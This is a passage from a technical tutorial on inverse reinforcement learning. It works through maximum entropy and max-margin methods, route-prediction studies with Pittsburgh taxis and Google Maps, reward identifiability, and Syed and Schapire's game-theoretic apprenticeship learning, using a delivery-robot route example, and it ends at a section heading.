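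But a maximum need not exist. On a graph of minutes against grass, C is a corner of the shape that encloses the four routes, so only a person who always takes C can average (4, 1). The formula gives every route some probability, so the gradient never reaches zero. Multiplying (−1, −0.5) by ten raises the probability of C to 0.993, and multiplying by a hundred raises it further. As the weights grow, gradient ascent turns them towards the direction (−0.8, −0.6), because the routes with rewards closest to C's account for almost all the remaining error. Maximum margin planning found these same weights from the same demonstration, and they leave A and B tied when C closes.

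Mixed choices give finite weights. Suppose the person took A twice, B six times, C ten times and D twice over 20 trips. The averages are again 4 minutes and 1.9 units of grass, and the gradient is zero at weights of about (−1.07, −0.53). Doubling these weights keeps the same trade-off between time and grass but raises the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.70. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses. A strong preference with noisy choices can give the same probabilities as a weak preference with careful ones, because only the product of β and w appears in the formula. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) therefore sets the noise parameter to 1 without loss of generality. If a designer instead fixes the length of w, β measures how well the features explain the choices, and a low value can indicate that a feature is missing.

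A penalty on large weights also keeps them finite. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* subtracts a multiple of each squared weight from the objective, so that highly specialised features don't make the model reproduce the training trips exactly. In the route example, if a person always takes C, a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of w results in weights of (−1.72, −1.39) and a probability of 0.79 for C.

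### Units of measurement

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that the guarantee for feature matching depends on the units of the features. Suppose a policy misses the demonstrator's total for one feature by a small ε. If the true reward uses units that make that feature's values a hundred times larger, the policy misses by 100ε in those units. This does not contradict Abbeel and Ng's proof, which assumes that the true weights have length at most 1 in the designer's units, but a designer who doesn't know the reward cannot check that assumption.

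Neu and Szepesvári tested the effect on 10-by-10 grids with five features. They replaced the features with random weighted sums of the originals, so the true reward stayed in the feature span. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and demonstrated policies. The mean error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method rose from 0.047 to 0.070. The error of their own natural-gradient method, which measures each step by the change in the policy rather than in the weights, stayed at or below about 0.005. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the max-margin errors with the original features had a deviation of 0.148, about three times their mean.

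Maximum entropy without a penalty doesn't have this problem. If the designer measures grass in units twice as large, every route's grass total halves, and so does the demonstrator's average. The same distributions still match that average, and the same one has the highest entropy. The weight on grass doubles to compensate. The same holds for Neu and Szepesvári's weighted sums, as long as the original features can be recovered from them. However, the search may take more steps, and stopping it early can make the result depend on the units.

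With a penalty, the units matter again. For the person who always chooses C, the penalised weights are (−1.72, −1.39). When C closes, a robot using these weights takes A, because its reward is −10.3 and B's is −10.7. If we measure grass in units twice as large and keep the same penalty, the weight on grass has to be twice as large to have the same effect, so the penalty shrinks it more. Converted to the old units, the weights learned from the same demonstration are (−1.39, −0.98), and the robot crosses the lawn by B instead.

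Setting the penalty's strength separately for each feature can prevent this. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's result for a learner that has to match each average only to within its sampling error. Allowing this error is equivalent to penalizing the absolute size of each weight, more strongly for features with more uncertain averages. If the strength is proportional to the sampling error, halving a feature's numbers halves the strength and doubles the weight, so the penalty is unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on the features' units, but it can still change if a designer replaces the features with mixtures of them.

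### From four routes to a road network

A road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing to the destination. The sum is 1 at the destination. For any other state, the algorithm takes each action, multiplies exp(reward) for the move by the sum at the next state, and adds the results. The probability of choosing an action is its share of that total. A second pass runs forward from the start with these probabilities and computes the expected visits to each state, which give the expected features and hence the gradient.

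Loops can make the sum infinite even if every reward is negative. If a junction has two loops, each with a total reward of −0.5, every extra lap doubles the number of possible paths and multiplies each path's weight by exp(−0.5), so their combined contribution grows by a factor of 2 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 1.21 per lap.

An older alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to one action at a time, using the reward of the best continuation after each action. Suppose three routes have equal reward, and two of them share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-level model first splits the probability equally between the two possible first roads, so the two routes that share a road get a quarter each and the third gets one half. The split can be different on the return trip, even though the routes are the same.

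Random outcomes add another difficulty, because a trajectory then depends on luck as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(w·φ(τ)) by the probability of each transition, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a safe action has a total reward of −2, and a gamble gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. The formula gives the gamble a weight of 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.50 and the safe action a weight of exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. The model therefore predicts the gamble 79% of the time, although the gamble's average reward is −5.

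Ziebart's later principle of maximum causal entropy avoids this by making each action as random as the feature constraints allow, given only what the agent has seen so far. The probability of the gamble then depends on its average reward and falls to about 5%. The two principles give the same probabilities when outcomes are certain. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the causal version to choose among policies that match the demonstrator's long-run features.

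### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model drivers' routes. They collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

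The reward had 22 features. They counted the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with different numbers of lanes, as well as the turns of each kind, from straight ahead to hard left. The learner had to predict the route of every test trip from its start and destination.

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched on at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
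| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-level model, best route under its costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best, but the action-level model achieved most of the improvement over the fastest route. Learning the weights from drivers seems to have mattered more than the choice between these two probability models. Maximum entropy had a larger advantage in the probabilities it assigned to real routes. Their average log-probability was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-level model, so maximum entropy made a typical real route about three times as probable.

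For the companion paper, the group asked the drivers what influenced their routes. Accidents, construction, time of day and sporting events all scored above 4 out of 5, and weather scored 3.6. The group then added features for time of day, day of the week, accidents, congestion and closures, and gave every road segment its own feature to account for influences they had not measured. After training on 80% of the trips, the model predicted routes that shared 82.6% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. The context features raised the accuracy of predicting the next turn from 91.0% to 93.2%.

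### Route learning at Google

The taxi study was the largest of its kind in 2008, as far as its authors knew. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) trained on 110 million trips over a network of 200 million states. Their features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and road type. They found maximum entropy accurate but slow, and unstable when rewards came close to zero because of its sums over routes with loops. Their algorithm uses the maximum entropy calculation for the first few steps of a route and an ordinary shortest-path planner for the rest. With ten maximum entropy steps, it trained 70% faster than the full maximum entropy method and gave slightly better routes.

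The global model matched the driver's route exactly on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for travel time with hand-tuned penalties. In a comparison across nine metropolitan areas, maximum entropy with a linear reward got 45.2% of driving routes exactly right. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network raised this only to 45.4%, while a linear model with a separate reward parameter for every road segment reached 49.2%. Accuracy was therefore limited more by what the general features omitted about particular roads than by the use of a weighted sum. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the segment's own parameter corrected for the error. However, the model with segment parameters gave real routes much lower probabilities on average than the linear model without them, and only combining it with a neural network fixed this.

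The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so they presumably reflect the app's suggestions as well as the drivers' preferences. Barnes and colleagues also tested on the same road network they had trained on. In their review, Tran and colleagues find limited evidence that learned route models transfer to other networks or predict the effects of actual interventions. They warn that a reward that reproduces present routes may not predict what drivers will do after a toll is added or a road is closed.

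## What demonstrations leave undetermined inside the feature span

The methods described so far return one list of weights, but the demonstrations usually fit many other lists equally well, even when the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Some differences between these lists never affect what the robot does, while others make it take a different route when the map changes.

### Each comparison keeps half of the weights

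A person who takes route C when A is also open shows that C has at least as high a reward, so w·φ(C) ≥ w·φ(A), or

w·(φ(C) − φ(A)) ≥ 0.

C takes 2 minutes less than A and crosses 1 more unit of grass, so C's features minus A's are (−2, 1). On a graph with one axis for each weight, the points with w·(−2, 1) = 0 form a line through the origin, and the weights that satisfy the inequality form the half-plane on one side of it. The other two routes give two more half-planes.

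| C compared with | Difference in features | Implication if a minute costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 1) | A unit of grass costs at most 2 |
| B | (1, −3) | A unit of grass costs at least 1/3 |
| D | (−1, −1) | A unit of grass costs at least −1 |

Apart from the all-zero reward, only rewards that penalize both minutes and grass satisfy the comparisons with A and B. The choice of C therefore shows only that crossing a unit of grass is as bad as losing between a third of a minute and two minutes. The comparison with D is redundant because C beats D on both features.

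The surviving weights form a wedge covering 45 of the 360 degrees of possible directions. Under the maximum margin weights (−0.8, −0.6), a unit of grass counts as much as 0.75 minutes. The altered losses changed this figure to 1 or 0.57, and the penalised maximum entropy weights gave 0.81 or 0.71. All of these weights lie inside the wedge, so the differences come from the margins, losses and penalties that the designer chose.

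In a full decision process, feature expectations μ replace the routes' features. The demonstrator's policy is optimal when w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0 for every other policy π. With more than two features, each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, and together they leave a cone with its tip at zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the same set as a normal cone, which contains the directions in which no achievable behaviour lies further out than the demonstrator's. Every policy that is optimal for some weights has its own cone, and the cones fill the space. On the four routes they cover about 143 degrees for A, 153 for B, 45 for C and 18 for D, so a person who picks C narrows the weights far more than one who picks A or B.

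Stated preferences also restrict the weights to half-spaces. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) fits weights by asking a person which of two trajectories is better. Each answer gives one half-space, bounded by a plane through the origin, whereas the choice of C gave three. But a well-chosen question can be more informative than a demonstration. After C is chosen, asking whether C is better than D would add no information, while asking whether A is better than B would cut the range at 0.75.

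### Mistakes and further demonstrations

So far we have assumed that the person always chooses the best route. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) list the sets of rewards consistent with several kinds of feedback, including demonstrations that may fall short of the best policy by up to t. If the person may pick a route half a minute worse than the best, the range of possible penalties for grass widens from 1/3–2 to 1/6–2.5. The scale of the weights must be fixed for such an allowance to work. Otherwise, a solver could divide all the weights by a thousand, and every route would be within half a point of the best.

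Further demonstrations only add constraints, so the set of reward weights that fit them all can shrink but never grow. More trips by route C on the same map leave it unchanged. If C closes and the person takes A, the penalty for grass must be at least 0.75; if the person takes B, it must be at most 0.75.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives a sufficient condition for a new demonstrator to shrink the set of possible rewards. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's declared shortfall is less than the share of their time spent on previously unvisited state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. With 10 pairs visited and 20% of the new demonstrator's time spent on other pairs, the condition holds if the shortfall is below 0.02, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. The proof assumes that no demonstrator performs worse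 than declared. If one does, the constraints may exclude the true reward.

### Scale and random choices

Multiplying all the weights by a positive number keeps them in the same cone, so with k features a perfect demonstrator reveals at most k − 1 numbers. In the route example, the single number is the ratio of the weight on grass to the weight on minutes, and the person's choice only narrows it to a range.

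A person who chooses at random, but favours better routes, reveals more. Under the Boltzmann model the log of the ratio of two routes' probabilities equals the difference in their rewards, so each comparison gives an equation instead of an inequality. Suppose the person takes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10. Then

−2w₁ + w₂ = log(0.50/0.10) ≈ 1.61
w₁ − 3w₂ = log(0.50/0.30) ≈ 0.51,

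and the only solution is the pair of weights that maximum entropy found from these choices, about (−1.07, −0.53). The wedge has shrunk to a point, scale included if β is 1. Cao and colleagues point to this contrast with Amin and Singh, whose demonstrators choose without randomness and therefore leave the scale open.

The extra information depends on the form of the randomness. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares two agents that face the same two actions, worth 0 and 2. One agent receives an entropy bonus, which makes it a Boltzmann chooser, so it takes the better action 88% of the time. An observer can compute from that figure that the actions' values differ by 2. The other agent pays a penalty on its squared probabilities and always takes the better action, so the observer learns only that the difference is at least 1.

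A rule that the demonstrator obeys has a similar effect. If the rule caps the better action at 75%, the entropy agent takes it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the rule computes a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.1, while one who knows about it can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.1. Similarly, a delivery driver whose company limits lawn crossings would appear to mind grass more than they do.

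### Features that every option shares

Suppose the designer adds a feature that counts how many times the robot rings the customer's doorbell, which is 1 on every route. The feature doesn't differ between routes, so any weight on it fits the demonstrations equally well. Modeling the demonstrator's choices as partly random doesn't determine the weight either, because the observed and expected totals are both 1 whatever the weight. Gradient ascent without a penalty will leave the weight at its starting value, and the designer might mistake that value for one learned from the demonstrations.

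A feature can also be underspecified, meaning that it varies but the demonstrations hardly determine its weight. Suppose D includes one flight of stairs and the other routes have none. With grass at 0.75 minutes per unit, C is 1.75 minutes better than D before counting the stairs. The choice of C therefore rules out only a liking for stairs worth more than 1.75 minutes a flight, and doesn't limit how bad they might be.

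Some features change over time regardless of what the robot does. If a robot operates forever and one feature is 1 whenever it rains, that feature's discounted total is the same under every policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the actions, no number of demonstrators is enough to recover an unrestricted table of rewards, even up to a constant.

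### Features that repeat one another

If the robot always travels at 1 metre per second, a route's length in metres is 60 times its duration in minutes. A reward with weight w₁ on minutes and w₃ on metres then depends only on w₁ + 60w₃. The pairs (−1, 0), (0, −1/60) and (1, −1/30) all give a reward of −1 per minute of travel, although the last appears to reward slowness. Neither weight can be interpreted on its own, and even its sign is arbitrary. If a new map includes gravel that slows the robot down, length is no longer proportional to duration, and the three pairs give different rewards for routes that cross the gravel.

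Features that are independent in general can still be redundant across the options the person had. Choices among four routes can't determine more than three weights, however many trips the learner observes, because four routes have at most three independent differences between them.

Repeating a feature leaves the feature span unchanged, but it can change what the robot learns. In the example of the person who always chooses C, with a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of w, listing minutes once gave learned weights of (−1.72, −1.39), and the robot took A when C closed. If the designer instead lists minutes three times under different names, such as driving time, task time and time on the clock, a total weight of m on minutes can be split into three weights of m/3. Their squares add up to m²/3, so the penalty on minutes falls to a third. The combined weights become about (−2.14, −1.57),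 and the robot takes B.

Shi and Knox try to remove redundant terms before fitting any weights. They draw a graph of which candidate measures cause which others, and they treat a measure as covered if it is on the list of reward terms or if all its causes are covered. For example, if travel time and slope together determine battery use, a list with those two also covers battery use. An algorithm then finds a minimal list that covers everything the designer cares about.

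Dropping a feature because it depends on other features is different from removing linear repetition. If battery use depends on the square of the slope, no weighted sum of time and slope reproduces it, so dropping it takes some rewards out of the span. Conversely, two measures with no causal link can still vary together on the available routes.

### Features that reproduce shaping

Designers often want to reward progress towards a goal. Suppose the feature for a move from s to s' is γh(s') − h(s), where h is minus the distance to the customer. This is potential shaping written as a feature, so its discounted total along a trajectory is −h(s₀), which no policy can change. (The trajectory must either never end or end where h is zero.)

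For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot starts 3 cells from the customer. If it goes straight there, the progress feature takes the values 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and the discounted total is 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. If it steps forward, steps back and then goes straight there, the values are 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and the discounted total is again 3. The weight on progress therefore does not affect the choice of policy, so no demonstration on this map can reveal it.

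A designer would more naturally write the feature as the number of cells gained on each move, without γ. Its discounted total then depends on the path, but only slightly when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99, the direct trip scores 2.97 and the trip with the step back scores 2.92. Demonstrations determine the weight in principle, but a learner would need very precise data to estimate it.

Demonstrations can leave feature weights undetermined even when no single feature is a shaping term, because features can combine to form one. Suppose one feature is the distance to the customer before a move and another is the distance after it. Each affects behaviour, and neither is a multiple of the other. But the distance before minus γ times the distance after is a shaping term, so adding any multiple of (1, −γ) to the two weights doesn't change the best policy.

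Cao and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a robot on a chessboard floor of dark and light tiles must move to a neighbouring tile at every step. With features for "on a dark tile" and "on a light tile", adding c to the dark weight and subtracting c/γ from the light one changes every policy's value by the same amount. The robot alternates colours whatever it does, so its route provides no evidence about either colour's weight.

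Shared features, repeated features and shaping all leave weights undetermined because, in each case, some weighted sum of the features has the same expected total under every policy. Adding that sum to the reward doesn't change how policies compare.

### When one demonstrator is enough

This gives an exact condition for entropy-regularised demonstrators, who maximise reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. Cao and colleagues show that the rewards consistent with such a policy are exactly

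R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

where E averages over the next state s' and v can be any function of the state. If R must also equal w·φ(s, a), there is one equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the k weights and one value of v for each state.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a rank test. Let Φ be the matrix with one column per feature and one row per state–action pair. Let S be the matrix with columns that generate all shaping terms. The demonstrator's policy determines the reward if

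rank [Φ, S] = rank Φ + rank S,

which means that the feature span and the set of shaping terms share only the zero reward. If they did share another reward, the learner could add it to the true one without changing the policy, so without safety constraints the condition is also necessary. When there are such constraints, their cost functions join S, and the paper claims only that the condition is sufficient. The test concerns the reward as a whole. To fix the individual weights, the features must also be linearly independent.

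Short lists help because they are more likely to pass the test. A grid with 36 cells and 4 actions has 144 state–action pairs, and the shaping terms take up 36 dimensions, so up to 108 features with random values would almost surely pass. Hand-designed features are less likely to pass, because designers tend to include measures of progress and sets of category indicators that add up to one.

Demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined if it can change during the task. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the reward can differ at each step. The policy then leaves one free number for each state at each step. They choose among the rewards that fit by preferring those that change least often or those built from the fewest features, which an algorithm supplies. The analyst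 chooses these preferences, as with Ng and Russell's margins.

### Two demonstrators

A second demonstrator with the same reward can remove ambiguity if they face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. A shaping term for one demonstrator usually isn't a shaping term for the other, so the combined demonstrations fail to rule out a change of weights only if it counts as shaping for both.

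*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise for linearly independent features. Let S₁ and S₂ generate the shaping terms in the two environments, each with n states, and let Φ hold the d features. Build the matrix

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | S₂ | 0 |
| S₁ | 0 | Φ |

If no weighted sum of the features is constant, the two policies determine the reward if and only if the matrix has rank 2n + d. If some weighted sum is constant, the rank is at most 2n + d − 1, and the policies determine the reward up to an added constant when the rank reaches that maximum.

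The paper applies the test to simulated firms that decide how much to invest. A state combines one of 20 levels of capital with one of 20 levels of productivity, and productivity changes independently of the firm's decisions. The two demonstrators are firms that face productivity shocks of different sizes. For an unrestricted table of rewards, the corresponding matrix has rank 552, below the required 799. The designers then restrict the reward to three features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The new matrix has rank 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, so the policies determine all three weights. The true reward was the first two features minus the third, so the example shows what a correct feature list achieves but not how to find one.

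An observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. The paper therefore also gives a test with a margin for unrestricted rewards. The second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix must exceed the estimation error multiplied by √(2m) and by the larger discount factor, where m is the number of actions. With four actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the singular value must be more than about 2.5 times the error. Cao and colleagues add that barely passing the test is not much use, because small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward when the singular values differ greatly in size.

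### Lane weights on the highway

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the five features for the car's position (three lanes and two verges) always sum to one, so giving all five the same weight rewards every situation equally. This is a deduction from their table of features, and it implies that only the differences between the learned position weights are meaningful. For the "nice" driver, the right lane is worth 0.024 more than the left, and adding 10 to all five weights would not change this difference.

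The method sets the zero point of the position weights. Its weights are proportional to the difference between two lists of feature expectations, and the five position entries have the same sum in both lists. The learned position weights therefore add up to zero, so a negative weight means that a position is worse than the average of the five. If exactly one of the ten distance features is also on at each step, the distance weights add up to zero too. The 15 weights would then contain only 13 independent numbers, or 12 ignoring scale.

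### New routes

Ambiguity in the weights is mostly harmless as long as the robot stays on the demonstrated map, because every list of weights consistent with the demonstrations makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, by definition. The ambiguity can matter for weights on the edge of the cone, including zero, because they make other policies optimal as well.

The demonstrations may not determine the choice between new options. Suppose the robot moves to another district and must choose between route E, with 7 minutes and 1 unit of grass, and route F, with 5 minutes and 3 units. Both of the penalties for grass below are consistent with the choice of C.

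| Route | Minutes, grass | Reward if grass costs 0.5 | Reward if grass costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (7, 1) | −7.5 | −8.5 |
| F | (5, 3) | −6.5 | −9.5 |

The robot takes F when the penalty for grass is lower and E when it is higher. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most methods pick one reward from the surviving set and treat it as the true one. With weights (−0.8, −0.6), the robot would take F, and if the true penalty for grass is 2, it would lose 2 minutes' worth of reward.

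They propose choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set instead. Always taking E loses at most 1.33, when the penalty for grass is 1/3. Taking E with probability 0.6 and F with probability 0.4 lowers the worst expected loss to 0.8. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. It measures how much harm the ambiguity can do, whereas Skalse and colleagues' criterion only separates harmless ambiguity from the rest. However, minimising the worst case gives the ends of the range as much influence as the middle, which seems too cautious for a designer who has some idea of how large the penalty should be.

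The demonstrations already settle many new choices. If route H takes 3 minutes less than route G and crosses 1 more unit of grass, H is better whenever a unit of grass counts for less than 3 minutes, which is true under all the surviving weights. In general, a new comparison is settled when its feature difference is a sum of non-negative multiples of differences from the demonstrations. Here the difference (−3, 1) is 1.6 times the difference between C and A plus 0.2 times the difference between C and B.

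### New dynamics

Weights that had no effect before can start to matter when the world responds differently to actions. On the chessboard floor, a learner may have ended up with weights of 5 for dark tiles and 0 for light ones. If the robot can now stand still, these weights make it stay on a dark tile forever, because at γ = 0.9 staying is worth 50, compared with about 26 for moving at every step.

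A progress feature can fail in a similar way if the designer stores its average value for each state and action. With the customer 2 cells away and γ = 0.9, a step forward earns 1.1. If the ground turns icy and the step fails half the time, the correct average falls to 0.65, but the stored value is still 1.1. Each attempt to cross the ice then earns an extra 0.45, times whatever weight the learner happened to give progress. Computing progress from the state the robot actually reaches avoids this error, because the total then telescopes under any dynamics.

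*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learned reward must match the true one up to a constant if it is to give the right policy after every small change in the transition probabilities and under every level of the safety constraints. The result applies to demonstrators that give every action some probability, as entropy-regularized ones do. An unrestricted table of rewards never meets this standard when there is more than one state, but a feature list that passes the rank test does.

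A designer who cares about only one new environment does not need to identify the full reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that every reward consistent with the existing demonstrations gives an optimal policy in the new environment if and only if observing another demonstrator there would not rule out any of those rewards. In a simulated grid with wind, four demonstrators under different wind patterns were enough to find an optimal policy for any other pattern, even though no number of them could have identified the full reward. The two investing firms had shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, yet the rewards consistent with both firms correctly predicted what a firm would do under shocks of 0.6, even without a feature list.

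## Assuming the sign of each feature's weight

A designer usually knows that the robot should save time and avoid grass, even if they can't say how many minutes a unit of grass is worth. Under the known-sign assumption, the designer states whether more of each feature is good or bad, and the learner considers only weights with those signs.

How many weights the sign assumption rules out depends on the demonstrations. If only routes A and C are open and the person takes C, the weights consistent with that choice span 180 of the 360 degrees of possible directions, and some of them reward the robot for driving on grass. Assuming that both features lower the reward leaves about 63 degrees, from weights that ignore grass to weights that count a unit of grass as 2 minutes. If all four routes are open, choosing C already implies that both features lower the reward, so the assumption rules out nothing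 more.

Knowing the signs of the weights helps most when there are many features and little data. With k features, the signs narrow the possible weight directions to 1/2^k of the total, which is less than a thousandth for ten features. Shi and Knox start their search from this smaller region when the designer has defined every feature so that more is better. Each of their questions rules out roughly half of the remaining weights, so knowing the signs should save about one question per feature.

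### A game against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used known signs to let a learner outperform its demonstrator instead of only matching it. They orient every feature so that more is better (minutes become minus minutes), require non-negative weights that sum to 1, and look for the policy that achieves

v* = max over policies π of min over weights w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E].

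This is a zero-sum game. The learner picks a policy, and an imagined opponent picks the weights that make that policy compare worst with the demonstrator's. The opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on one feature, so the inner minimum is the learner's smallest gain over the demonstrator on any feature.

Suppose the person demonstrates route D, which takes 5 minutes and crosses 2 units of grass.

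| Route | Minutes saved | Grass avoided | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching would reproduce D. The game's solution is C, which is better than D on both features, and v* = 1. Mixing routes can't improve on this, because no route scores more than 1 above D when the features have equal weights.

The game value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the players can move in either order without changing the value. If the opponent chooses the weights first, the learner can choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. So v* is positive only if the demonstrator's policy is not optimal under any permitted weights. Here, D is the best route only for someone who likes both long trips and grass.

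### The multiplicative-weights method

The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so writing out the whole game is impractical. Syed and Schapire adapted a method by Freund and Schapire that doesn't require listing every policy. It starts with equal weights on the k features and repeats three steps for T rounds.

1. Scale the weights to sum to 1, and compute the optimal policy for the resulting reward.
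2. Work out that policy's feature expectations μ.
3. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β^G(i), where G(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

The features lie between −1 and 1, so G(i) lies between 0 and 1. It is larger for features on which the policy does well compared with the demonstrator. Since β is below 1, those features lose relative weight, and the learner chooses the next policy with more weight on the features on which the last one did badly. At the end, the learner picks one of the T policies uniformly at random and follows it.

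With D demonstrated, equal weights make C the best route. C improves on D by the same amount on both features, so the weights stay equal and every round returns C. The weights change if the person instead takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, which averages 4.8 minutes and 1.6 units of grass. C then saves 0.8 minutes but only 0.6 units of grass, so weight shifts towards grass. Once grass has more than two thirds of the weight, A becomes the best route, and because A is slow, weight shifts back towards time. In the long run, about one round in 15 returns A, and the mixture of A and C gains about 0.67 on each feature.

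Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value of the learner ≥ value of the demonstrator + v* − ε

if the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε'(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2/(ε'(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Here ε' is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting allowances for an imperfect planner, inexact feature expectations, recordings cut short and any part of the reward outside the feature span. This guarantee, unlike Abbeel and Ng's, sets no upper limit on how well the learner can do.

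The bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k log k. If the permitted error is a tenth of the largest possible value, going from 6 features to 64 multiplies this bound by about 2.3, compared with about 17 for the projection method. With 64 features, δ = 0.05 and no other errors, the formula requires about 14,000 demonstrations, while Abbeel and Ng's requires about 100,000. But Syed and Schapire believe their analysis of the data would also apply to the projection method, so the reduction in demonstrations probably comes from a better proof.

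### Driving with good, bad and absent demonstrators

They compared the two methods on a simulated three-lane highway. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 off the road and 1/2 on it. One demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

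| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

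After the fast demonstrations, the learner did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, explains that the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case any slower policy would be worse than the demonstrator's. Since no policy can beat top speed, this possibility also makes v* zero, so the theorem guaranteed only that the learner would be no worse than the demonstrator. The drop from 1.1 collisions to 0.5 went beyond that guarantee. Syed thinks such improvements probably occur because, among policies with the same smallest gain, multiplicative weights tends to find one with a large second-smallest gain, and so on through the features. He proves this only under technical conditions.

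The bad driver's demonstrations seem to have had no influence, since the learner drove just as it did without a demonstrator. The assumption that collisions are bad came entirely from the designer. That is useful when the assumption is right, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when it is wrong.

To run the method without a demonstrator, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so the learner maximises its smallest feature total. The policy it chooses therefore depends on the units of each feature. On the four routes, the robot would take B 75% of the time and C the other 25%, because this mix averages 3.25 minutes and 3.25 units of grass, which makes the larger of the two numbers as small as possible. If the designer recorded time in hours instead, the robot would take A about 90% of the time.

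A demonstrator reduces this problem but does not remove it. Syed asks whether a car would drive faster if the designer measured speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and shows that rescaling features can change the solution of a game. For the person who alternates between A and B, measuring grass in units twice as large makes the learner choose A on one trip in five instead of one in 15.

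### When the designer doesn't know a sign

If the sign of a feature's weight is uncertain, Syed and Schapire advise listing both the feature and its negation, so that non-negative weights on the pair can produce a positive or a negative overall weight. Doing this for every feature restores all the rewards that Abbeel and Ng allowed, but it also reduces the learner to imitating the demonstrator. If the learner differs from the demonstrator on a feature, it falls short on either that feature or its negation, and the opponent can put all the weight there. The learner's worst case is then negative. Since the optimal worst case, v*, is at least zero, an optimal learner must match the demonstrator exactly on every feature.

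A single pair of features with opposite signs is enough to make v* zero. Suppose the designer is sure of the sign for grass but lists minutes with both signs, and the person demonstrates D. The learner must then average 5 minutes to match D. Taking routes A and C half the time each does this and crosses 0.5 units of grass on average, compared with 2 on route D. But the smallest gain is zero for both the mixture and D, so the guarantee is no better for the mixture.

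Indicator features that always sum to one have the same effect without negations. If each region of a grid has its own feature, more time in one region means less in another, so a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every feature must match the demonstrator on all of them.

### Solving the game with one linear program

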